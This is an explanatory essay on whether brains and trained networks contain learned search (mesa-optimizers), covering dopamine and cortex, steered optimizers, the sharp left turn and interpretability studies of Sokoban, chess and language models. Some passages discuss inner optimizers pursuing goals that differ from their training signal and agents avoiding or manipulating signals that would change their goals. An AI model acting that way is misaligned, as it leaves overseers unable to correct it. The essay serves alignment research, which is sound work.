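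Demski describes a range of systems. A bottle cap has no sensors and does the same thing whatever happens. A thermostat corrects the temperature, and a plant makes many such corrections at once, though no single part of it represents a target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but if it calculates its course from a formula, it doesn't search. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection. Demski thinks systems begin to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program in this range.

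Demski counts a bandit problem as control because each pull brings a real win or loss, so the agent has to weigh what it might learn against what it might lose. The problem still resembles selection in that every arm stays available and no pull changes the arms' payoffs. It would be much closer to selection if the agent could test the arms without winning or losing anything and only its final choice counted.

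By this reasoning, slow learning poses a different problem for an animal than for a machine. Wang and Kurth-Nelson wanted only the network they had at the end of training, so its early mistakes didn't matter. An animal has to find food while dopamine is still changing its synapses. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since Demski regards natural selection as selection even though every generation has to survive.

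A reader familiar with control theory objected to the idea that people use control when search takes too many resources. If a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants 102°F, there are countless heating schedules to try, but none will beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm. The reader argued that people search when they don't yet know which actions help. Demski replied that search needs knowledge too, and works best in games like chess, where the rules are completely known. The hot tub is still a useful comparison for the cortex, because an animal that has already learned a good rule for choosing between levers through training has little reason to search each time.

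One co-author explained why the 2019 paper concentrated on selection. A system that searches should keep choosing options that score well on its objective even in unfamiliar situations, whereas a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, since a controller might also behave coherently in a wide range of situations. The group had looked for a purely behavioural distinction, because behaviour is what causes harm, but hadn't found one.

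Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, suggested that internal search is a special case of Flint's optimizing systems. A reader answered that a search uses a model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, a mouse could compare every route on an outdated mental map and choose one that now ends at a wall. Shimi replied that the target could lie inside the searcher, since its internal state still moves reliably towards the option that looks best. The reader accepted that the system's boundary could be redrawn this way, but pointed out that not every search improves its answer step by step.

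The program that minimizes (x² − 2)² by solving an equation performs a small internal search when it compares three points, but it fails Flint's test. A thermostat passes Flint's test without searching. A system can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other, so a result about the whole mouse and its levers can't show whether its cortex searches.

### What the bandit network is evidence for

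Shah objected that the result in Scholl's post followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. In a bandit problem, the agent doesn't know which arm is better, so any good policy has to depend on the history of choices and rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so one should expect a trained network to explore and then settle on an arm, just as one expects a network that plays the video game Pong to respond to the ball's position.

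Shah accepted that the network learns through its activations, and that this could be called a separate learning algorithm. But he considered the result almost no evidence that the weights encode a search, because good behaviour doesn't reveal how the network produces it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also looked inside their network and found units that tracked value and volatility. Those units show that the network stores useful estimates, but it could do so without comparing plans.

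Hubinger agreed that the result didn't show anything about the network's internal structure and so wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization. This puzzled Scholl, because the 2019 paper says that this kind of research seems closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other work in machine learning. The two statements are compatible, because the paper reports only that the researchers claim their networks run a learning procedure of their own, and a learning procedure doesn't have to involve search.

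Nevan Wichers illustrated the objection with a rule that could solve such a task without considering possible actions and evaluating them. The agent picks the picture that brought the highest reward in the last ten steps 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random. With two pictures, it will choose the better one 95% of the time whenever that picture brought the highest recent reward, because half of its random picks will also be correct.

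Gwern, a writer who follows this research closely, answered that such a rule would need only one unit to track the leading option. Researchers usually argue, partly from the activity of many units, that these networks approximate the best possible Bayesian strategy. For a bandit with fixed payoff probabilities, a Bayesian learner only has to remember how often each arm has won and lost. If all payoff probabilities start out equally likely, an arm with three wins and one loss has an estimated payoff of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67.

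Gwern called this amortized inference. The heavy computation happens during training, and the finished network only updates its record and applies what it learned. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the network is crude, but it makes internal search less likely. If the network has already learned what to do for each possible record, it can act without searching.

In a similar experiment by researchers at OpenAI, a network quickly found its way out of unfamiliar mazes. Scholl said he found it hard to imagine how a network could do this without something one could reasonably call searching. He also cited a test designed to distinguish model-free learning from look-ahead planning. The two-step task is one such test, but doing well on it doesn't prove that an agent looks ahead.

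He joked that he was becoming a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search almost everywhere. Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a mesa-optimizer by definition, because it must be able to learn quickly. No experiment could then provide evidence for or against mesa-optimization in such systems.

Scholl's other argument relied on the brain. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in the way Wang and colleagues propose, and the prefrontal cortex searches, then the brain would be a case of one learning algorithm producing another that searches. The brain was also the only highly competent general learner known to exist when Scholl was writing in 2020, so he thought this case should make people expect the same in future AI.

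This argument doesn't depend on the small network searching, so Shah's objection doesn't defeat it. But even if dopamine trains the cortex and the cortex searches, the ability to search might come from wiring that evolution built or from learning to predict observations. Scholl would also have to show that training by reward produced the search. Whether dopamine trains the cortex at all is still in dispute, and a single example would be weak evidence about machines even if the argument succeeded.

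Demski took a middle position, describing a spectrum from learning a task to learning how to learn, with the Pong player near the first end. The closer a system is to the other end, the less its training determines what it will do, which leaves more room for it to pursue the wrong goal. He thought the bandit result was weak evidence that systems would move in that direction. He didn't think the danger depended on search, because a controller that is as effective as a searcher is just as worrying.

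### Steered optimizers

A month before Scholl's post, Steven Byrnes (2020) proposed a different description of the brain in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*. He calls a system an "optimizer" if it at least sometimes plans ahead in pursuit of goals, even inconsistent ones, and he chose this wording so that people would count. His question is how the planner relates to the process that guides it.

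| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the inner algorithm comes from | The outer process discovers it | Designers write it, or evolution builds it |
| What the outer process does | Runs the inner algorithm, scores it and modifies it | Watches it and sends rewards or other signals as it runs |
| Where the inner goals come from | Whatever happened to score well, if there are any goals | The inner algorithm forms them from the signals |
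| Amount of training | Probably millions of episodes | As little as one very long episode |

Byrnes thinks the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, starts with a general ability to learn, model the world and plan, and that older parts of the brain steer it. If someone tries a new food and loves it, a signal from these older parts gives the neocortex a new goal, and the person may then plan a trip to a different shop to buy more. Evolution has also searched over designs for the whole brain, so the brain fits both columns of the table. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* similarly divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, and predicts that this division will yield some of the most useful ideas for AI alignment.

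Commenting on Scholl's post, Byrnes said "mesa-optimizer" was a poor description of the brain at the level of dopamine and cortex. He doubted that a competitive planner would emerge from training alone. AlphaGo searches possible moves because DeepMind programmed it to, and he thought evolution had similarly built the cortex's basic algorithm.

Scholl asked whether a steered optimizer differs in that it keeps receiving rewards, but objected that Wang and colleagues' network kept learning after the outer signal stopped. The objection is only partly right, because the network still received each reward as an input.

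He also doubted that dopamine labels much of what people think about. Byrnes answered that nearly every thought wins out over others because the brain predicts more reward from it, but that the rest of the brain can check very few of these predictions. For example, it can register pain directly, but it can't tell whether a sentence is clever. A hermit writing a book might spend years pursuing clever phrases with no outside signal of whether they are any good.

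On Byrnes's account, the cortex could be an optimizer in the 2019 sense without being a mesa-optimizer that dopamine produced. Evolution would have supplied its ability to plan, and dopamine would supply some of the goals it plans for. Wang and colleagues' simulations don't test this, because their network began with random weights and had no planner for a reward signal to steer.

### What misalignment inside a brain would look like

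If the cortex has goals of its own, they might conflict with the signals that train it. Scholl found it notable that people don't regularly suffer fatal failures of this kind. The clearest candidate he could think of was anorexia. One reader saw no reason to expect such failures to look dysfunctional. People with the "wrong" goals would still want to stay alive and gather resources, so people might just pursue a wider range of goals than their genes can explain.

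Demski proposed a more specific standard, under which a catastrophe for the dopamine system would be a cortex that systematically gets little dopamine reward, perhaps while manipulating the system. He expected dopamine to correct most such patterns gradually, but not necessarily all. For example, members of an ascetic religious group may keep well away from temptation, so they never receive the rewards that would change their behaviour, while the group's approval rewards them for holding out.

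Byrnes gives a more ordinary example of the same strategy. Someone may refuse to try a drug because they expect it would make them want more. Their present goals lead them to avoid a signal that would change those goals. He adds that practically every "productivity hack" is an attempt to manipulate one's own future rewards.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, doubted that the inner procedure's goal in Wang and colleagues' model could come to differ very much from the original goal. He argued that training selected the procedure because it did well on the same task, so its goal should remain a recognizable special case of the original. If circumstances changed, further training would adjust it, apparently over days rather than years. He expected overspecialization instead, as when older people's habits suit the society they grew up in better than the present one.

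A gap between goals and training can also arise without any search. If someone reverses the reward inputs of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's frozen network, it seeks the worse arm. During training, its rule could have been aimed at either payoffs or inputs of 1, much as the maze network's could have been aimed at either doors or red things. The paper's author wanted to keep this gap, though here the goal is only an observer's description of what the network does.

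### Evolution as the outer optimizer

Many writers use evolution to argue that a similar gap could open suddenly in AI. On their account, evolution slowly built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have added them. Training might likewise create something inside an AI that improves much faster than training could improve it. Alignment researchers call this hypothetical jump the "sharp left turn".

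In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that evolution is a bad analogy for training AI. In each generation, the animals of a species together take many billions of learning steps. When they die, their learning is lost, and differences in reproduction slightly change the traits of the next generation. Evolution is therefore far slower than the learning it produces, and human abilities could grow quickly once people passed on what they had learned.

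Pope says that to reproduce those conditions, a developer would have to build an obvious inner optimizer whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He uses "optimization power" loosely here, not as a number of bits. One critic replied that human culture wasn't such a sudden break, since other animals also teach their young and beavers leave dams to their descendants. The critic thought it would be surprising if so large an advantage hadn't evolved before humans.

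Pope's objection is much weaker against the dopamine analogy. In the basic bandit simulation, slow training continued over thousands of episodes, while the fast procedure started afresh in each one. The fast procedure didn't vastly outpace the slow training, which could keep correcting it. In this respect, dopamine and cortex resemble machine training more closely than evolution does, and they give less reason to expect a sudden jump.

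Pope's argument also leaves open whether AI systems will search. Shah had expected training to produce heuristics rather than search, because search uses more computation and training favours efficiency. After OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, a commenter called this expectation ironic in retrospect. These models can write down several plans, compare them with a stated goal and choose one.

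Whether that search is internal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system includes the written reasoning, the options and the objective can be explicit. If it includes only the network's weights and activations, we can't tell from the writing whether the network also searches internally. The person with a spreadsheet, whom Barnett accepted as an optimizer, raises the same problem, because some of that person's search happens outside the brain.

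## Evidence of search inside brains and trained networks

To show that a system searches, a researcher has to establish that it represents its options before it acts, that it scores them, and that changing the scores changes what it does. Good behaviour alone can't establish this. Recordings can reveal the options and sometimes the scores, but researchers can show that the choice depends on them only by interfering with them in an experiment.

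### Food that a rat no longer wants

Outcome devaluation directly changes the score an animal gives an outcome. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported an experiment in which hungry rats made either 100 or 500 lever presses that earned sugar pellets. Away from the lever, he then gave some of them pellets followed by an injection that causes nausea, which made them dislike the pellets. Later he let all the rats press again without delivering any food, so they couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing. Among the rats with 100 rewarded presses, those that now disliked the pellets pressed less than those that didn't, but the dislike made little difference among the rats with 500.

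The usual interpretation is that a moderately trained rat predicts the pellet and considers how much it wants one now, whereas an overtrained rat presses out of habit. A purely model-free learner would keep pressing at either stage, because its stored value for pressing changes only when it presses and experiences the result. The shift to habit is harder to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to induce it with extra training in five experiments and failed each time.

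Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged either the prelimbic or the infralimbic area, two neighbouring parts of the rat prefrontal cortex, before training. Rats with prelimbic damage kept pressing a lever for a food after eating their fill of it, even when they had had little training. Rats with infralimbic damage still pressed less when full, even after training that would normally produce a habit. The prefrontal cortex therefore supports habits as well as choices based on outcomes. Ostlund and Balleine (2005) found that prelimbic damage after training did not stop rats from adjusting their pressing. The prelimbic area seems to help rats learn what pressing a lever leads to, but they can later use this knowledge without it.

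Devaluation is also only modest evidence of search, because the rat has to look just one step ahead, from the lever to the pellet, and compare pressing with not pressing. In larger problems, an animal may plan over some parts and rely on habit for the rest. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, simulated a learner whose planning half could track only a few branches of a small decision tree. Tracking the branches that had led to reward usually worked better while the reward stayed in the same place. Tracking those nearest the start worked better just after the reward moved, though in one case this advantage lasted only about 25 episodes. They suggest that the cortex learns the general structure of a task while subcortical circuits learn from reward, much as the rival to Wang and colleagues' theory proposes. They have not yet tested this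 on animal data.

### Activity that runs ahead of the animal

In the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, each "place cell" fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate a rat's position from its brain activity. When Johnson and Redish (2007) did this with rats that had paused at a fork in a maze, the estimated position moved ahead of the rat, down one path and then the other. Kay and colleagues (2020) found that the estimated position can alternate between two possible paths about eight times a second while the rat keeps running.

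The recordings don't show that the brain scored its options, though it seems to be going through them. In rats awake on a W-shaped track, Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted the short bursts of activity in which hippocampal cells replay paths. The rats then made more mistakes on trips that required them to remember where they had just been, but not on simpler return trips. The bursts therefore matter to some choices, but interrupting them is a much cruder intervention than making one path seem better or worse.

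Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) connected these bursts to Wang and colleagues' prefrontal network in a simulation. Their network could either move through a maze or spend time imagining a route, and training by reward taught it when imagining was worth the delay. Its pauses resembled people's thinking times, and its imagined routes resembled the replays in rats. But Jensen and colleagues had built in the ability to imagine routes, so the network only had to learn when to use it.

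### How many moves ahead people plan

Board games allow much deeper planning than levers do. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a search model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, explores the most promising line, assumes that the opponent will reply well, and drops poor branches. It also occasionally misses a pattern, as people do.

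The model predicted 40.8% of the moves of 40 players, far more than chance, and it did not predict well without the tree search. In another ten players, the squares the model examined correlated fairly well (0.54) with the squares the players looked at. The model fit best with a search depth of four to six moves, counting both players' moves. When 30 people practised over five sessions, their ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. By the model's estimate, 36 of those points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer oversights.

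These depths come from a model, since nobody can observe the tree in a player's head. van Opheusden and colleagues note that the later moves in a plan are only loosely worked out, and that their model often keeps searching after it has settled on a move. To match people, the model expanded its tree about 636 times per move on average, according to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Barnett's claim that people consider three or four alternatives, but a brain may reach the same moves in far fewer steps. People new to a game seem to plan quickly and not very deeply, so the amount of search depends on practice.

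### Chasing two prey at once

Some skilled behaviour looks more like control than search. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of compositional control*, asked people to chase fleeing squares on a screen with a joystick. Usually there were two squares, which could differ in speed and in the points they were worth. The best-fitting model treats each person's movement as a mixture:

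movement = w × (steering towards prey A) + (1 − w) × (steering towards prey B)

Each part of the model corrects the distance to one prey and the difference in velocity, and a "meta-controller" adjusts w from moment to moment. This model did better than one in which people chase only one prey at a time, with an average probability of 84% across participants. People spent 36 to 43% of the time at intermediate values of w, from 0.15 to 0.85. The model does not list possible routes or compare where they lead.

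Nineteen of the participants were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, became more active before a person switched prey. Chericoni and colleagues could use this activity to predict the direction of the switch about 61% of the time. They could identify the direction from hippocampal activity only after the switch, and they couldn't identify it from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, although they recorded fewer neurons there. The brain therefore represents something like w. But they recorded activity without altering it, and their method doesn't always distinguish one kind of controller from another. In simulations, it identified the type of controller they favour 43% of the time.

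### Tiny networks and ideal learners

Simple choice tasks may not need search. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An and colleagues trained very small networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people, using eight datasets from six reward-learning tasks. Networks with only one to four units often predicted the choices better than standard models. Because the networks were small, the researchers could plot how each reward or loss changed a network's state. They found strategies that the standard models leave out, such as a learning rate that depends on the learner's current state.

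An animal's choices are poor evidence that it compares plans if a couple of numbers, updated after each trial, can predict them. Its brain may still use more than those numbers.

Networks trained to earn reward on such tasks perform almost as well as the best possible learner. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on prediction and bandit problems simple enough for the ideal Bayesian strategy to be calculated, and the networks behaved almost identically to it. They could also translate a network's internal state into the ideal learner's record of past results, and the ideal learner, continuing from that record, behaved much as the network did. This supports Gwern's description of such networks as amortized inference, which needs no search. The result doesn't extend to every design, as shown by the transformers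 whose choices changed with the order of past pulls.

### A planner inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. The network runs its internal computation three times before each move.

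Simple classifiers called probes, trained on the activations at each square, predict whether the network will later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, their predictions map the network's plan. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. Making the network stand still for five steps at the start improved its plans.

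Bush and colleagues then edited the network's plans by changing its activations. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and made changes that favoured the long one. When they changed the last layer, the network took the long route itself in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

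Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain groups of activations, one for each direction, mark where a box will go. The connections between them extend a path one square at a time. A wall produces a negative value that spreads back along the path and erases it, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. When the researchers stopped the network from carrying these activations between steps, its success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the remaining groups.

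The researchers conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The network forms and compares routes, and the strength of an activation works as a score. But it is less clear that the network represents an explicit objective, because the same activations hold both the plan and its score. The score also differs from the training reward. The network lost 0.1 points for each step in training, yet the activations don't measure path length. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer path.

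This result weakens Byrnes's doubt that training alone would produce a competitive planner, at least for one puzzle. It also fits *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), which argues, as Shah did, that training usually favours heuristics over search, but makes an exception for problems with few shortcuts, such as random mazes. The result doesn't show that dopamine could train a planner in the cortex, because dopamine is an imprecise training signal.

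### Looking ahead at chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network picks a move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero on chess puzzles. In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the network's activations at one square with those from a slightly different position. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activations in one layer reduced the odds of the correct move as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. A probe could also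 predict that second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it were considering both.

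The network can find a good move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked highest at an intermediate layer but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of who would win also favoured the right move. The late layers biased the output towards safer play. When the researchers shifted the activations to counter this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

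Leela's network represents future moves, and its choice depends partly on them, but it isn't a clear example of picking the option with the best score. It was also trained to match the moves that a search program explored most, whereas the Sokoban network was trained only on rewards from the game.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer may also run a learning procedure on the examples in its input. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the number that goes with 3. Gradient descent can fit the rule y = wx by starting with w = 0 and repeatedly adding

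η × Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the prediction for 3 goes from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching the right answer of 6.

After the first step of gradient descent, the prediction for a new input x is η × Σ yᵢxᵢx. Attention, the central operation in a transformer, computes a similar sum. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the values attached to them, giving more weight to closer matches. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such step exactly. When they trained small transformers on such problems, the trained layers did nearly the same thing. While a trained network carries out the step, w exists only in its activations, and the network's own weights stay fixed.

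Von Oswald's group calls this mesa-optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that fitting a line to data doesn't make a network an agent. It is also doubtful that large language models learn from examples this way, because the order of the examples often changes a language model's answer but makes no difference to the calculation above.

### What language models work out silently and in writing

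Researchers at Anthropic traced some of the silent reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model represented Texas internally as a step toward answering Austin. When completing a rhyming couplet, it represented possible rhymes before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that ended in another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. The couplet result shows that the model represented options and that these affected its choice, but only over one line of verse. It doesn't indicate how much newer, far more capable models can plan silently.

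Written reasoning is easier to study. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same four-in-a-row game as the people. They turned 9,696 written chains of reasoning from 14 models into search trees. The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered.

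The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning in three models and had each model choose again. Without the passages about the move it had originally chosen, the model picked a different move in 32 to 60% of cases. Restoring only the passages about that move's immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5 and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper look-ahead as well barely changed it further. The models therefore made little use of the deep plans they wrote out. They might still look ahead silently, because a model could work out more about a position than it writes down. The experiment also covers only one game, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

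### Brains and networks on one scale

| System | Options before the choice | Scores | Effect of interfering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats pressing a lever | Inferred from behaviour | Current value of the food | Spoiling the food reduces pressing, except after long training |
| Rats at a fork | Recorded in the hippocampus | Not established | Interrupting replay causes some errors |
| People playing four-in-a-row | Inferred from moves and gaze | Inferred from moves | Not tested |
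| People chasing prey | Recorded as a balance between two targets | Partly recorded | Not tested |
| Sokoban network | Read from activations | Strength of activation | Editing a plan usually redirects the network |
| Leela's network | Read from activations | Present, but sometimes overridden | Disturbing a future move makes the right move less likely |
| Language models playing four-in-a-row | Written out | Mostly immediate consequences | Deleting deeper look-ahead changes little |

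The evidence from networks is more direct, because researchers can read a network's whole plan, change it and observe the result. No experiment on the prefrontal cortex has done anything close to this. The evidence from people covers deeper planning, but it depends on a model of their behaviour. Neither kind of evidence shows that dopamine-driven learning produced search in the cortex.

Devaluation would also be a hard test for the game-playing networks, because their inputs give the state of the board but not the current value of a checkmate or a box on a target. Like an overtrained rat, a Sokoban network with frozen weights would keep solving puzzles after its designers stopped rewarding it. Yet the network plans much further ahead than a rat needs to in order to pass the test. Search and sensitivity to an outcome's value are therefore separate abilities.

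### Whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Testing for this doesn't require looking for search inside the system. One of their examples is a mouse on ice that can go left or right to look for cheese. A causal diagram shows how the mouse's choice affects its position, and how its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The diagram also has a variable for the rule behind each of these links, such as how slippery the ice is. The mouse counts as an agent if changing those rules would change how it chooses.

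Devaluation is similar to this test because it changes the link between the food and its value. Even more similar is contingency degradation, in which the experimenter gives a rat so much free food that pressing the lever no longer makes food more likely, and the rat then presses less.

The result depends on whether the test includes the process that created the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For the same reason, they generally count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but not the frozen policy it produces.

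Wang and Kurth-Nelson's frozen bandit network is an exception, because it passes by itself on the kinds of change it trained for, such as a swap in payoffs. The frozen Sokoban network replans when walls appear or disappear, but it would probably fail if pushing a box left moved it right, because its connections encode the effects of each push.

Whether a rat passes the test can also depend on whether it must adapt at once or has time to relearn. Adams withheld the pellets during his final test so that his rats couldn't learn from new experience, and the overtrained rats failed. If pressing had produced the pellets they now disliked, they would have had a chance to learn to stop.

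## Whether brains minimise or maximise any quantity

Whether a brain "optimizes" depends on what the word means. An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it dislikes is choosing badly, but the training that made it press so reliably had earlier improved its supply of food. Optimization may mean improvement, where the brain changes in ways that raise or lower some quantity, such as food per minute; representation, where something in the brain stands for that quantity; or optimality, where the animal gets as much of the quantity as possible.

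A brain could meet one of these standards and fail the others. A beginner at the piano improves but does not play optimally, while an insect that inherited a perfect reflex would behave optimally with no improvement. The square-root program from earlier lowers (x² − 2)² without ever calculating it, because each step uses only the slope, 4x(x² − 2).

### Cost functions

A cost function, or loss, measures how badly a system is doing, and training a neural network means lowering it. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed that brains lower cost functions too. They acknowledged that "many processes can be viewed as optimizations", including the laws of physics, so they claimed more specifically that the brain can work out how each neuron in a many-layered network contributed to a result (credit assignment), and that it can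 set which cost functions its networks learn from.

On their view, these functions differ between brain areas and change as an animal grows up. An area that recognizes faces might first learn to detect two dots above a line. Later, signals connected with social rewards might train it to tell expressions apart. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that engineers write the loss functions in AI. In a brain, genes and other brain areas would have to supply them, much as in Byrnes's account of steering.

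Richards and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, recommended explaining brain circuits by their objectives, learning rules and architectures instead of by what each neuron responds to. This approach has had some success. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) reports that gradient descent in an artificial network reproduced changes in monkeys' visual cortex after the monkeys learned to recognize objects. But the researchers used gradient descent as a standard for how a network should change, and accept that the cortex may learn differently. A good fit to brain data also doesn't identify the brain's objective. In a large comparison cited in *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), networks with quite different objectives and designs predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well.

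Marblestone and colleagues suggested four kinds of test:

- Guess the cost function and check whether a trained brain is close to its minimum.
- Track many synapses during learning and see whether they mostly move downhill or mostly circle around.
- Alter some synapses and see whether learning undoes the damage, which is Flint's test applied to connection strengths.
- Find the connections that carry error signals and stimulate them, to impose a cost function of the experimenter's choice.

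Most of these were out of reach in 2016. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) still found rapid growth in the number of theories and relatively little experimental confirmation.

### The gradient argument

Richards and Kording (2023) defended the approach in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, using a short piece of mathematics. Let w be the list of an animal's synaptic strengths, Δw a small change to them, and J any smooth measure of how well the animal does. The gradient ∇J lists how steeply J rises with each synapse. Then

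J(w + Δw) = J(w) + Δw · ∇J + terms of order |Δw|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Halving the change roughly quarters the last terms, so they hardly matter once the change is small enough. If J goes up, then to first order

Δw · ∇J > 0

Suppose there are two synapses, the gradient of J is (2, 1) and the change is (0.1, −0.05). The dot product is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so J rises by about 0.15, even though the second synapse's change alone would lower it.

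The condition is weak, because about half of all small random changes would meet it and improve J. To keep improving, a brain needs some information about which changes those are, but it doesn't have to calculate a gradient. It could alter one synapse slightly, check whether J improves, and reverse the change if it doesn't. Marblestone and colleagues call this the "twiddle" algorithm, and it is far too slow for a brain with trillions of synapses.

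Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, took the argument further. They proved that if a small change improves performance, one can always write it as the gradient multiplied by a certain kind of matrix (symmetric and positive definite). This is the form of natural gradient descent, which takes the steepest route when distances count for more in some directions than in others. In the example, a matrix with rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.15) works:

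0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

−0.1 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = −0.05

The theorem also covers learners that have setbacks, as long as they end each stretch of time better off than they started it. Their average performance over such a stretch then improves steadily.

However, the matrix is derived from the change after it has happened. Any other improving change would also have a matrix, so the theorem doesn't distinguish one learning mechanism from another. It also assumes improvement, so it doesn't show that brains improve anything. A theorist who fixes the matrix in advance does make a prediction. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2020) describes two theories, from 2007 and 2013, of how a neuron adjusts its sensitivity. They share a cost function but measure distance differently, so they predict different adjustments.

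### Error signals for individual neurons

Backpropagation gives every weight in an artificial network its own correction. For a long time many neuroscientists doubted that the brain had anything more precise than signals like dopamine, which go out to large groups of neurons at once.

In principle, a broadcast signal can be enough for neurons to follow a gradient. In node perturbation, neurons vary their activity at random, and a connection strengthens if the variation it contributed to led to a better result than usual. Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, mapped the wiring of a songbird's basal ganglia with electron microscopes and found that it fits a model of this kind. For example, as the model predicts, the fibres that carry exploratory variation end mostly on the shafts of dendrites, the branches through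 which neurons receive signals. Node perturbation follows the gradient only on average, and it learns slowly when many neurons vary at once.

The best evidence for something more precise came out in February 2026. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their team connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a visual display, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The mouse got a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less. The team therefore knew which way each neuron ought to change. Researchers normally don't know this, which had held up earlier work. The mice learned the task within a week. While they learned, the two groups of neurons received opposite error signals at their dendrites, and when the team suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn.

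Dopamine alone couldn't easily produce opposite signals in neighbouring neurons, so finding them is strong evidence against the view that the cortex has only broadcast signals. It is weaker evidence for backpropagation, which would give each synapse a separate, correctly sized correction rather than give two groups of neurons opposite signals. These neurons also controlled the reward directly, whereas the difficult part of credit assignment is getting the right signals to neurons many steps away from the result. *Local processors*, a review from October 2026, still treats that as an open question. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) proposes a circuit in which special error neurons pass corrections from one area to the next, but it is a model, not an experiment.

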